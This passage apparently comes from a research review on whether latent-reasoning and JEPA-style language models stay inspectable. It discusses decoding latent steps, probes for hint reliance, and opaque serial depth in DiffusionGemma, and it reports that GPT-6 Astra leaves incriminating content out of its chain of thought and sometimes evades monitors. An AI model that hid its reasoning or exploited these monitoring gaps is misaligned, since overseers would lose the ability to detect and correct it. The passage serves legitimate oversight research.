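| Written reasoning | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On ProsQA, the pause model, which has no feedback, did nearly as well as Coconut. It also put increasing probability on the correct branch at later steps, a pattern that Hao and colleagues had taken as a sign of search. The mixed-schedule model kept the feedback but showed the opposite pattern. The pattern therefore depends on the training schedule, and someone who took it as a record of the model's reasoning would be misled.

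On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without the latent steps, and CODI lost more than a third, so reading the steps there could give a monitor useful information.

### Recovering the arithmetic

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each latent step and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. In the puzzle example, a Coconut model's top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the results of the three written steps in order. They then automated the search for whole solutions, working backwards from the answer to check whether the numbers each calculation needed appeared at earlier steps.

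For problems the models answered correctly, the search found a known correct solution in 65 to 93% of cases, depending on the model. For problems they answered incorrectly, the rate was 24 to 36%. In a check using solutions borrowed from other problems, the search found the best of five only 2 to 8% of the time.

The range of 65 to 93% is generous because the search could take numbers from the question instead of finding them in a latent step. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe disallowed this, the rate fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to between 8 and 17% for the other three models. Those models mostly encode the results of calculations and not their inputs. With question numbers allowed, a correctly answered one-step problem can pass automatically, because the answer and both inputs are already available. The borrowed solutions are a weak control for this, since their numbers usually don't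 appear in the question.

The search method itself also causes part of the gap between right and wrong answers. When the model answers wrongly, the search can succeed only if the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position, which was true only about half the time. The search could therefore succeed on at most about half of the wrong answers, however clearly the latent steps encoded the rest of the solution.

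Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a better test that doesn't need a known solution. They guessed which calculation each latent step encoded, then changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. For example, raising the time per crossword from 10 minutes to 12 should change the 30 to 36. They made three such changes for each step. For Coconut on GPT-2, they verified a full solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one change per step had to work, and for 67% when all three did. They used 460 problems chosen to suit the method, with no repeated numbers and every number a single token.

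This shows that the decoded number depends on the question in the right way, but the model might still not use it to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues found correct intermediate results more often in their pause model than in CODI, even though the pause model solved far fewer problems.

To find out which positions affect the answer, they used causal tracing. They ran the model on one question and recorded its hidden states, then ran it on a different question and put some of the recorded states back. The score is

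$$1 - \frac{\text{distance from the original output, with states restored}}{\text{distance from the original output, without them}}$$

where the distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the other question puts the output 2.0 away from the original and restoring the states brings it back to 0.5, the score is 0.75. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent steps together recovered the original output better than restoring any other group of positions, for both Coconut and CODI. Individual steps had small effects. On ProsQA, restoring the latent steps recovered nothing.

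Latent steps clearly affect the answers to arithmetic problems, and a reader can often decode sensible numbers from them. To test whether the decoded numbers are what affect the answers, researchers have to change one inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) replaced hidden states in CODI and found evidence that its latent steps can store intermediate results. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent steps are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

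### Detecting reliance on a hint

A monitor may not need the whole solution if it can detect one kind of behaviour. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* tests this on Llama-3.2-1B models that reason in writing, reason latently or answer directly. The researchers added a hint to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1,020. They counted a model as relying on the hint if adding it switched the model's answer to the hinted one. The monitor had to detect this reliance using only the run that included the hint.

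The original latent models rarely followed hints in mathematics, so the researchers first fine-tuned all the models to follow them. They then compared probes on the hidden states with monitors that read text, which for latent models came from the logit lens. The table gives the AUC scores (0.5 is guessing). Scores on familiar data were calculated from the changes the researchers report.

| Model and monitor | Maths, familiar data | Maths, new data | Questions, familiar data | Questions, new data |
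|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Direct answer, probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

In mathematics, written reasoning helps a monitor because it often contradicts an answer the model took from a hint. The answer disagreed with the last calculation in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. Written reasoning helps less in everyday question answering, where a model can write plausible support for almost any answer. Training a decoder for each latent step didn't help monitoring. On everyday questions, SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same uninformative phrase for every step.

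In the bottom row, a probe did at least as well on a model that doesn't reason before answering, so the signal it detects must be available without any reasoning steps. The probes mostly relied on the hidden state at the answer. These results show that a monitor with access to the model's internals can detect reliance on a hint, but not that it can follow latent reasoning. On new everyday questions, the SIM-CoT probe's accuracy was close to chance.

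A probe also has to learn from labelled examples of the behaviour. Without such training, an off-the-shelf language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.87 on the new mathematics problems. A person reading the text might also notice misbehaviour that nobody had thought to label.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, is much larger and passes on hidden information differently. It has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for any token. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds, then adds the finished block to the text and starts another.

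Each round passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. To make the vector, the model averages the embeddings of all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities at that position. If it gives "fish" a probability of 0.7 and "help" 0.3, the vector is $0.7\,e_{\text{fish}} + 0.3\,e_{\text{help}}$. The next round can therefore use both options, although at most one of them appears in the draft.

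Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated upper bounds on the model's opaque serial depth. If nobody can read what passes between rounds, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so in practice the larger figure would be about a third as high.

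To decide between these figures, they limited what the vectors could carry. At each position, they kept only the token probabilities above 3% and spread the rest evenly over the vocabulary. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests didn't fall. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of the kept tokens matched, or were similar in meaning to, the final token at that position or a nearby one. This suggests that the vectors mostly hold guesses about the text. But the kept tokens retained their exact probabilities, so the model could still pass on some information through those numbers.

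Engels and colleagues also found that monitors could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's. They compared how well a monitor can tell whether a change to the prompt affected the model's reasoning, and which method the model used to solve a problem. The comparison doesn't cover catching misbehaviour, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one dataset that tests for it. DiffusionGemma's responses also ran over many blocks, which it writes in order, like an ordinary model.

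Within a block, the order of the text can differ from the order in which the model worked it out. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. The model's leading guess was 9 until it had filled in the later reasoning, and then it changed the answer to 8. In another test, the model continued a number sequence but had to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers and then replaced it. The finished text doesn't contain the digit that the calculation depended on, so a monitor would need the intermediate drafts to see it.

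### Which hidden states count as readable

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that current latent reasoning models largely encode processes people can interpret. Engels and colleagues believe that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues are more cautious and classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, although they know of the tests on its vectors.

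The disagreement is mainly about when to decide whether a state is readable. Engels and colleagues test the finished model, while Sheffield and colleagues want a rule that developers can apply before training, when they can still choose another design. Under their rule, a state counts as readable only if pre-training on human-understandable material gave its possible values their meaning, and developers haven't since changed the model to treat those values as another kind of data. A blend of the tokens "fish" and "help" fails the rule because human text contains no such token.

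The rule applied before training doesn't account for written reasoning that becomes garbled during reinforcement learning, or for latent states that turn out to be easy to decode. Tests on a finished model can detect both, but their results apply only to that model and the behaviour tested. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for reading internal states can fully replace written reasoning, and predict that these tools will become less effective as models grow.

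Engels and colleagues attribute their result partly to a design that keeps DiffusionGemma's vectors close to word embeddings. They warn that a different design or heavy reinforcement learning could make the latent states much harder to read. A developer therefore can't assume that the figure of 1.1 will carry over to the next model.

### From six latent steps to thousands

The Coconut and CODI results are weaker evidence about large models than the DiffusionGemma results. Most of the models in the Coconut and CODI studies have between 124 million and about 1 billion parameters, though *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) goes up to 4 billion. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used six latent steps, as did Aswal and colleagues. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, GPT-2 Small has a depth of about 800 on a text of 1,024 tokens, so six latent steps come to about 4,800. For Llama-3.2-1B, six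 steps come to about 6,800. Both totals are below the 10,458 for a single ordinary pass through Llama 3.1 405B, so these experiments involve less hidden serial computation than a large standard model can do before it writes one token.

Coconut and CODI also learn from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that this may be why they could decode the latent steps. If a model instead learned latent reasoning during pretraining, or through rewards for correct answers alone, its training would do less to keep its intermediate results close to words.

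In the one comparison of model sizes, moving from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-1B changed the share of verified solutions by no more than 8 points for CODI but lowered it by up to 49 points for Coconut. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, but the Coconut result shows that a decoding method that works on one model can work much less well on another about ten times its size, even with the same latent mechanism.

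### Written reasoning as the baseline

Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection, mostly in tests where OpenAI instructed it to, but found no evidence that it was concealing reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard tests.

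The cause is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which repeats some of its layers before it writes each token. Repeating all of a model's layers $k$ times multiplies its opaque serial depth by $k$. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, and that this may have contributed to the decline. According to Fortune, several safety experts were less worried about Astra's reasoning than about other companies adopting looping and taking it further.

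Monitors for latent reasoning should therefore be compared with monitors that read models' actual written reasoning, which may leave out what a monitor needs. OpenAI says its results underscore the need for ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought. Probes and decoding methods developed for latent models could also help with such audits.

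## Whether latent prediction makes a language model easier to inspect

Auditing a model without relying on its chain of thought requires reading its hidden states. So far, latent losses have made this easier in one modest way, which is that probes predict upcoming tokens better in some hybrids than in ordinary models. In theory a latent loss could help more, but a model can have low token and latent losses while its hidden states contain information that common tools miss.

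### Three ways to score a hidden state

Hong's theorems describe what a low loss guarantees. He trained no models, so the theorems show what can happen and not how often it does. He separates three risks, where $f$ is a function that predicts the next hidden state from the current one:

| Risk | Formula | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Token risk | $R_{\text{tok}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t)]$ | The prediction of the next token |
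| One-step latent risk | $R_1 = \mathbb{E}\lVert f(h_t) - h_{t+1}\rVert^2$ | One prediction that starts from the true hidden state |
| Open-loop latent risk | $R_H = \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat h_{t+H} - h_{t+H}\rVert^2$ | The result of running $f$ on its own outputs for $H$ steps |

Ordinary training lowers only the token risk, and many hybrids also lower some version of the one-step risk. The open-loop risk matters when the predictor runs without seeing the text, such as when an overseer uses it to forecast the model's hidden state eight tokens ahead.

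A low value of one risk guarantees a low value of another only under extra conditions. A low one-step risk implies nothing about token prediction unless the hidden state contains the information the next token depends on. A low one-step risk keeps the open-loop risk low at every distance if $f$ brings different states closer together at each step, but otherwise the errors can keep growing.

### A count that the output head ignores

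One of Hong's constructions splits the hidden state into $(T, s)$. $T$ contains everything the next token depends on, and the output head uses only $T$, so the token risk is as low as possible. $s$ takes a small random step with every token.

Suppose a text records a series of coin flips, with the tokens "heads" and "tails" each having a probability of 0.5. $T$ only has to record these odds. Let $s$ be 0.1 × (heads − tails), counted over the text so far. Each flip moves $s$ up or down by 0.1, which is a squared change of 0.01. A predictor that doesn't see the flips can do no better than predict that $s$ stays where it is. Its expected squared error grows by 0.01 with each flip and reaches 1 after 100 flips, even though every token prediction gave the correct odds.

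The logit lens would miss $s$ and show 50/50 whatever the count. A linear probe on the whole vector could recover the count exactly, but only if the inspector thought to look for it. The problem is probably less severe in a real model, where the output head usually computes many more scores than the hidden state has components. Every direction may therefore have some effect on the scores, but some effects could be too weak to change the top tokens.

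This construction is compatible with NextLat's theorem. NextLat's small network receives each new token as input, so it could add or subtract 0.1 after every flip and predict the next state exactly. Both of the theorem's conditions would then hold, and the hidden state would be a belief state that also contains a useless count, which the output head doesn't reveal.

The same gap affects the decoding of latent reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found intermediate results with the logit lens, which shows only what the output head responds to. A model could carry other information from one latent step to the next in directions that barely affect the head's output.

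### A forecast that fades

Hong's example of a state $h$ that is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise shows how quickly a forecast can lose its value. The noise has a variance of 1, so the best predictor's error after one step is $R_1 = 1$. After two steps, the first noise term has shrunk to 0.9 of its size, which contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the new noise contributes another 1. After $H$ steps the total is

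$$R_H = 1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots + 0.81^{H-1} = \frac{1 - 0.9^{2H}}{1 - 0.9^2}$$

This gives 4.29 for $H = 8$ and approaches 5.26 for large $H$. The limit equals the variance of $h$, so in that limit the forecast is no better than always guessing the average. The predictor explains 81% of the variance one step ahead and 19% eight steps ahead.

More training wouldn't fix this, because the predictor is already the best possible one. An overseer who knew only the one-step error would overestimate how far ahead the forecast is useful. Hong's general bound is too loose to help much. If $f$ shrinks distances by a factor of $L$ at each step, the open-loop risk stays below $R_1/(1-L)^2$, which is 100 in this example, while the true limit is 5.26. An overseer can avoid the problem by measuring the error at the distance where the forecast will be used. NextLat's drafts show a similar decline in a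 trained model, agreeing with the main model less and less over eight tokens.

### Compression also removes information

If two texts lead to exactly the same hidden state, no probe on that state can tell them apart. Hong calculates that merging the texts in this way raises the token-prediction loss by the average divergence between the correct distribution after each text and the blend of those distributions, which is the best prediction the shared state allows. The loss doesn't increase if the correct distribution is the same after both texts.

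An inspector may still want to know which of the two texts the model read. Once a taxi has reached a corner of Manhattan, the streets it took to get there don't affect the rest of the route. A perfectly compact model would drop those streets from its final hidden state, although its lower layers would still hold them. Teoh and colleagues count this merging as a success. It is one for predicting routes, but it would be a problem for a probe meant to recover where the taxi has been.

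Boukhari's text encoder shows a mild version of this, since the latent loss made wording harder to probe but not sentiment. Whether a latent loss helps an inspector therefore depends partly on whether the information they want helps predict the target.

### Hidden states have no fixed axes

Training a language model to predict tokens does not give the individual components of its final-layer hidden state a fixed meaning. Suppose a state has two components, $a$ for sarcasm and $b$ for French, and the score of some token is $3a + b$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the score is 7. If the model instead stores the sum $u = a + b$ and the difference $v = a - b$, the state is $(3, 1)$. An output head that computes $2u + v$ still gives a score of 7. Every prediction stays the same, but each component now mixes sarcasm and French.

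Hong's result on invertible matrices covers every such change of coordinates at the final layer. Inside the network there is less freedom, because some operations treat each component separately. A rotation turns all the vectors together and preserves their lengths and angles. Other changes stretch some directions more than others, and this affects many of the measures that researchers report:

| What an inspector might use | After a rotation | After stretching some directions |
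|---|---|---|
| A single component | Can change meaning | Can change meaning |
| A newly fitted linear probe | Same accuracy | Same accuracy |
| Distances and angles between states | Unchanged | Change |
| Effective rank | Unchanged | Changes |
| A newly trained sparse autoencoder | Same quality possible | Quality can change |

(The probe's accuracy stays the same only if the fitting puts no penalty on large weights.)

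A falling latent loss can reflect a change in the scale of the hidden states instead of a more predictable model. For example, halving every hidden state and doubling the output head's weights leaves every token probability unchanged but cuts a squared-error latent loss to a quarter.

### When separately trained models agree

JEPAs trained without a token loss can have much less freedom in their coordinates. In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved that, under some conditions, separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to a rotation or reflection. The theorem is a version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, who suggested that image and text models come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow.

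The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of scenes. One encoder takes photographs as input and another takes captions, and each photograph or caption identifies its scene completely. Training pulls the vectors of paired inputs together. To prevent collapse, it also requires the vectors' components to be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the photograph pairs and the caption pairs link the same scenes, both encoders solve the same mathematical problem with different inputs. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, the two encoders must represent each scene with the same vector, up to a rotation shared by all scenes.

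The choice of pairs decides what the encoders learn. Balestriero and LeCun call two captions of the same photograph good views, and two masked copies of one caption bad views. Masked copies share the caption's wording, so an encoder trained on them encodes that wording in part of its vector, even though the wording has no counterpart in the photograph. By this definition, next-token prediction also has bad views, because the start of a document shares its style with the continuation.

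Balestriero and LeCun trained three small text encoders on the same photo captions and compared them with DINOv2, an image model. They fitted one rotation on about 1,000 photo-caption pairs and checked how often it matched a photograph to its own caption among 1,000 captions. They also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of each encoder's 32 leading dimensions the photographed scene explains.

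| Training | Correct caption found, % | Share explained by the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Good views | 24.6 | 0.80 |
| Bad views | 13.3 | 0.66 |
| Next token | 11.8 | 0.61 |

These results support the claim that the choice of pairs changes what the vectors contain. The theorem itself has a narrower reach.

### Two objections to the theorem

The weak point is the condition that the problem has only one solution up to rotation. This condition usually fails when every training pair shows the same scene twice, according to *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026).

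A world with three equally common scenes shows why. Suppose each encoder outputs a single number:

| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Encoder B | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

Both sets of numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Both encoders give any two photographs of the same scene the same number, so both have a latent loss of zero. In one dimension, we can only keep every number's sign or flip it, and neither turns A's numbers into B's. A probe could separate scenes 1 and 2 in encoder A but not in encoder B, which gives both scenes the same number.

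The theorem can still apply if training also pairs different but related scenes, which Balestriero and LeCun's formal definition allows. Li accepts that their experiments are evidence for good views, but says they don't test the theorem, because a caption describes only part of a photograph. Balestriero and LeCun say no experiment meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

The other objection concerns SIGReg, which guarded against collapse in the experiments. An encoder that represents only the scene produces one output per scene, and a few separate values fit SIGReg's Gaussian target poorly. Also encoding irrelevant variation, such as wording or lighting, spreads out the outputs and improves the fit. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, constructs a case with 512-component vectors in which this benefit outweighs the worse latent prediction. An encoder that represents only the irrelevant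 variation has a total loss of 1.27, lower than the 2.18 of the best scene-only encoder. The case is artificial, since two of its 513 scenes make up half the data. It rules out a general guarantee that scene-only encoders have the lowest loss, but it doesn't show that real encoders keep irrelevant variation for this reason.

Xu also tested how useful such encoders are for predicting tokens, which matters more for hybrids. In a task with two possible tokens, the correct one depended partly on the scene and twice as strongly on a second variable, analogous to wording. A JEPA whose vectors closely matched the scene had a token loss of 0.674, barely better than guessing (0.693), while an encoder trained on next-token prediction reached 0.387. When the token depended only on the scene, the JEPA did better by 0.017. A model needs information about wording to generate text, even though losing that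 information would improve the match with photographs.

Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover hybrids. The theorem assumes that the loss compares two encodings directly, which excludes designs with a learned predictor, such as NextLat. A hybrid also relies mainly on its token loss to prevent collapse, and the token loss allows stretching as well as rotation. LLM-JEPA's pairs of descriptions and code come closest to good views. NextLat and Semantic Tube Prediction compare parts of one text, which are bad views under Balestriero and LeCun's definition.

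### Moving a probe between models

Agreement between models would be useful to an inspector because labelled examples are expensive. Suppose someone has used thousands of labelled conversations to train a probe for deception in one model, and wants to use it in another. If the second model's vector is a linear function of the first's, $z_2 = W z_1$, the probe's weights $a$ can move with it:

$$a^\top z_1 = a^\top W^{-1} z_2 = (W^{-\top} a)^\top z_2$$

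The new weights $W^{-\top}a$ give the same score. To find $W$, the inspector needs inputs that both models can process, but no new labels.

In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose this for separately trained image models. They trained two JEPAs on photographs of the same toys taken from angles 160 degrees apart. A linear map fitted from one model's vectors to the other's explained 89% of the variance on held-out images. But the figure was 88% for a method that reconstructs missing pixels and 99% for MoCo v3, which learns by matching different versions of an image. It was still 62% when they shuffled every pixel, so a fairly high score doesn't require a shared representation of objects.

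JEPA scored 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 44% for the next-best method. Zhang and colleagues also report 87% for JEPA on ImageNet in a separate comparison, so it is hard to say how well a probe would transfer. The models process only images, so the results are weak evidence about hybrids.

Even if the theorem held for hybrids, it might not make probes much easier to move between models. Balestriero and LeCun show that under ideal conditions next-token training determines the hidden states up to an invertible linear map, and the formula above requires nothing more. Paired examples are also easy to collect, by running both language models on the same texts. Fitting either a rotation or a general linear map takes at least about one pair per vector component, or 16,384 pairs for Llama 3.1 405B.

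A rotation would mainly make the transfer more reliable. A general map has about twice as many numbers to estimate, and its inverse can greatly magnify small errors in some directions, whereas a rotation leaves their size unchanged. A rotation would also preserve the strength of steering directions relative to the hidden states.

### Comparing the evidence from trained models

The measurements on trained models mostly describe the geometry of the hidden states. The table compares what each kind of training changed with what an inspector could do as a result.

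| Design | Change in the hidden states | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-JEPA | A linear map relates descriptions to code | None shown for reading either one |
| Semantic Tube and Step Prediction | Straighter or smoother paths | Short forecasts, but little help in finding mistakes |
| NextLat | Lower rank, more merging of equivalent routes, later tokens easier to probe | Better forecasts of upcoming text |
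| LightMTP | Later tokens moderately easier to probe | Better forecasts of upcoming text |
| DLLM-JEPA | More drift on some tasks | Older tools may need refitting |
| Boukhari's encoder | Wording harder to probe | Less information about wording |
| Coconut and CODI | Intermediate results sometimes decodable | Partial replacement for written steps |

Straight paths alone explain very little. If one component of the hidden state counted tokens, two consecutive stretches of ten tokens would each move the state by 10 in the same direction. If the other components moved it by 2 in unrelated directions, the cosine between the two changes would be 0.96 and the tube loss 0.04. The counter would make the path almost straight, whatever the text was about. There is no evidence that trained models do this, but measuring straightness would not rule it out.

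A low effective rank is also hard to interpret. Rescaling every direction of the hidden states to have the same variance, and adjusting the output head to match, would raise the effective rank to its maximum without changing the predictions. The merging of equivalent routes in NextLat is more informative, because Teoh and colleagues measured it by what the model generates, which doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the hidden states.

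If the linear map in LLM-JEPA reliably links the vectors for English descriptions to those for code, an inspector might train a probe on descriptions of programs that delete files and then use it on the programs themselves. This would work only if the vectors haven't partially collapsed, which a good linear fit can't rule out.

The probes for later tokens remain the strongest evidence for latent losses, but they predict only words. A better test would compare matched models on something that matters for oversight, such as whether a statement is false. Researchers could train a hybrid and an ordinary model on the same text, train a probe on each with the same labelled statements, and compare the probes' accuracy on new topics. They would then have to alter each model's activations along the direction its probe found and see whether the model's answers change.

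### Refitting tools after training

The drift that Nam measured after fine-tuning could come from a change of coordinates or a loss of information, and either could make an old probe fail. His measure can't distinguish between them because it only compares the directions of average hidden states.

A fitted linear map could help to distinguish a linear change in the hidden states from other changes. An inspector could run both versions of the model on the same texts, fit a map $W$ from the old hidden states to the new ones, and test it on further texts. If $W$ explained nearly all the variance and had a stable inverse, the inspector could use it to convert the old probes without new labels. If $W$ fitted poorly, the model would have lost, added or rearranged information in a way that a linear map can't capture, and the probes would need new labelled examples.

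Researchers could use sparse autoencoders to test whether a latent loss separates concepts more cleanly. These learn a large set of features and reconstruct each hidden state from the few that are active. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that the features are often meaningful, but that researchers still debate how well the method works. It scores the features against a list of known concepts, such as the word "actor" as the subject of a sentence. The score is the probability that a feature is more active in an example that contains the concept than in one that doesn't.

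Researchers could use the same score to compare a hybrid with an ordinary model trained on the same text. For a fair comparison, they would have to train a separate autoencoder on each model. An autoencoder trained only on the ordinary model might reconstruct the hybrid's hidden states poorly simply because the two models use different coordinates. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no sparse-autoencoder study of a hybrid, though a single search could easily miss one.

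## Whether the promised control survives in a token-generating model

LeCun's safety claim depends mainly on a planner that checks the predicted results of its actions against explicit cost functions. The hybrids use his way of training representations but have no such planner, so they lack the control it would provide. Developers could add a cost-based search to a hybrid, but they could do the same with an ordinary language model. Some other designs let people strengthen or weaken named concepts inside the model, which changes what it writes but doesn't directly limit the effects of its actions.

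### Choosing actions by their predicted cost

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent whose main parts are a perception module, a world model, a cost module and an actor. LeCun defines a world model as a model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action (quoted in Brown University, 2026). The states are vectors, and he proposes training the world model as a JEPA.

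To plan, the agent first uses its perception module to encode the present situation as a vector $s_0$. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the state after each one, and the cost module scores those states. The actor then adjusts the actions to lower the total cost. Once the actor has found a low-cost sequence, the agent carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost from data.

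The slides of LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, put a task cost on the final state and guardrail costs on every predicted state. With $w$ as the weight of the guardrails, the agent solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\; C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + w\sum_{t=1}^{T} G(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose the task is to free 100 gigabytes on a full disk, and the agent considers two actions. The task cost is 1 for every 10 gigabytes the agent falls short of that target, and the guardrail cost is 10 if the only backup is gone.

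| Action | Predicted result | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total, $w = 1$ | Total, $w = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old backups | 100 GB free, no backup left | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Compress the logs | 60 GB free, backup intact | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With $w = 1$, the agent compresses the logs. If $w$ falls below 0.4, it deletes the backups, because this kind of guardrail penalizes an action but does not forbid it. The agent also deletes them if the world model wrongly predicts that another copy exists, since the penalty is then zero.

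The design is attractive because someone can find the guardrail and change it. Raising its penalty from 10 to 20 affects every plan that the world model predicts will destroy the backup, including plans that nobody thought of during training. Fine-tuning a language model on examples of good behaviour gives no such assurance for new situations. LeCun draws this contrast in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

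So far this is an argument about a design. The 2026 slides show robots that plan with a learned world model called DINO-WM. The only objective in its planning diagram is to minimize the distance between the predicted final state and the target, so the example demonstrates planning toward a goal but not a guardrail.

### What a hybrid keeps

LeCun's agent can also act without planning. In this reactive mode, a policy maps the state to an action, $a = A(s)$, without using the world model or the cost. A language model generates each token in much the same way.

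A language model that reasons in writing can write "deleting these would leave no backup" before it chooses a command. The 2026 slides therefore go too far in describing agents built on language models as purely reactive, with no way to imagine the effects of their actions. But the model has no separate cost function that an outsider could set, and it could write that sentence and delete the backups anyway.

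Adding a latent loss doesn't change this. Gradient descent minimises the loss during training, but the finished model doesn't minimise anything when it generates text. The table shows which parts of the planner each of two hybrids has.

| Part of the planner | LLM-JEPA | NextLat, with its small network kept |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the present state | Hidden state | Hidden state |
| Prediction of what an action leads to | None | Next hidden state for each candidate token |
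| Cost of a predicted state | None | None |
| Search for the cheapest action | None | None |

NextLat comes closest because its small network has the form $\mathrm{Pred}(s, a)$, with the token as the action. The prediction heads of LightMTP and NCP-ArchPreview receive only the past, so they can't be used to compare the results of different choices.

NextLat's states also summarise a text, whereas LeCun's summarise the world. After the command to delete a folder, NextLat's network predicts how the text will continue. If the training text includes the output of commands, that prediction could reflect some of the command's real effects, but it won't reflect a lost backup that no later text mentions.

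LeCun's agent can lose its guardrails in a similar way. Planning is slow, so he proposes training the reactive policy to imitate the planner's choices. In the disk example, the policy would learn to compress the logs. On a new machine where compressing them stops a running service, the planner could predict the failure, but the policy would probably compress them anyway. A language model fine-tuned on a planner's choices would have the same weakness.

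### Scoring drafts before writing them

A developer could restore part of the planner by keeping NextLat's small network and adding a cost. The system would draft several continuations of, say, eight tokens, use the small network to predict the hidden state at the end of each draft, and score that state with a probe $G$ for the outcome to avoid. For a draft $y$ of $H$ tokens, the total could be

$$-\log p(y \mid h_t) + w\,G(\hat h_{t+H})$$

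The first term keeps the text plausible. If the model gives "delete the old backups" a probability of 0.6 and "compress the logs" 0.1, their first terms are 0.5 and 2.3. If the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.1 and $w = 3$, the totals are 3.2 and 2.6, so the system writes the safer line, "compress the logs".

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $7 \times 10^{40}$ possible eight-token drafts. LeCun notes that gradient-based planning may be ineffective when actions are discrete, as tokens are, and suggests methods such as tree search. In practice the system would score a few dozen drafts and the guardrail could only choose among those, so if every draft deletes the backups, the system would still write one of them.

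The forecast would also have to extend far enough to include the harm from a command, which may appear hundreds of tokens later, but NextLat's predictions get worse with each step. For long plans, LeCun proposes a hierarchy in which an upper level predicts coarse states far ahead and sets subgoals for the level below, with guardrails at both levels. He leaves open how an agent would learn to break a task into subgoals. HiLP, the hybrid with two levels of prediction, does not solve this problem, because its upper network forecasts without taking the model's upcoming tokens as input.

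Searching also makes errors in the estimated cost more dangerous. Suppose 100 drafts all have a true cost of 5, and the probe's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 2.5. The system picks that draft because the probe underestimates its cost the most, and this underestimate tends to grow as the system considers more drafts.

A system can search over candidate texts without a latent loss. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika discuss systems in which a language model produces many candidates and a separate network rates them and picks the best. LeCun says these systems do search, though he no longer counts them as pure language models. An ordinary transformer can process each draft in full, so the rating network can use the true hidden states or the text itself. Scoring with NextLat's network would take less compute but be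 less accurate. The system would also depend on that network at run time, since deleting it would change which draft the system outputs. A monitor could still read every draft, including the rejected ones.

### Whether the costs would be right

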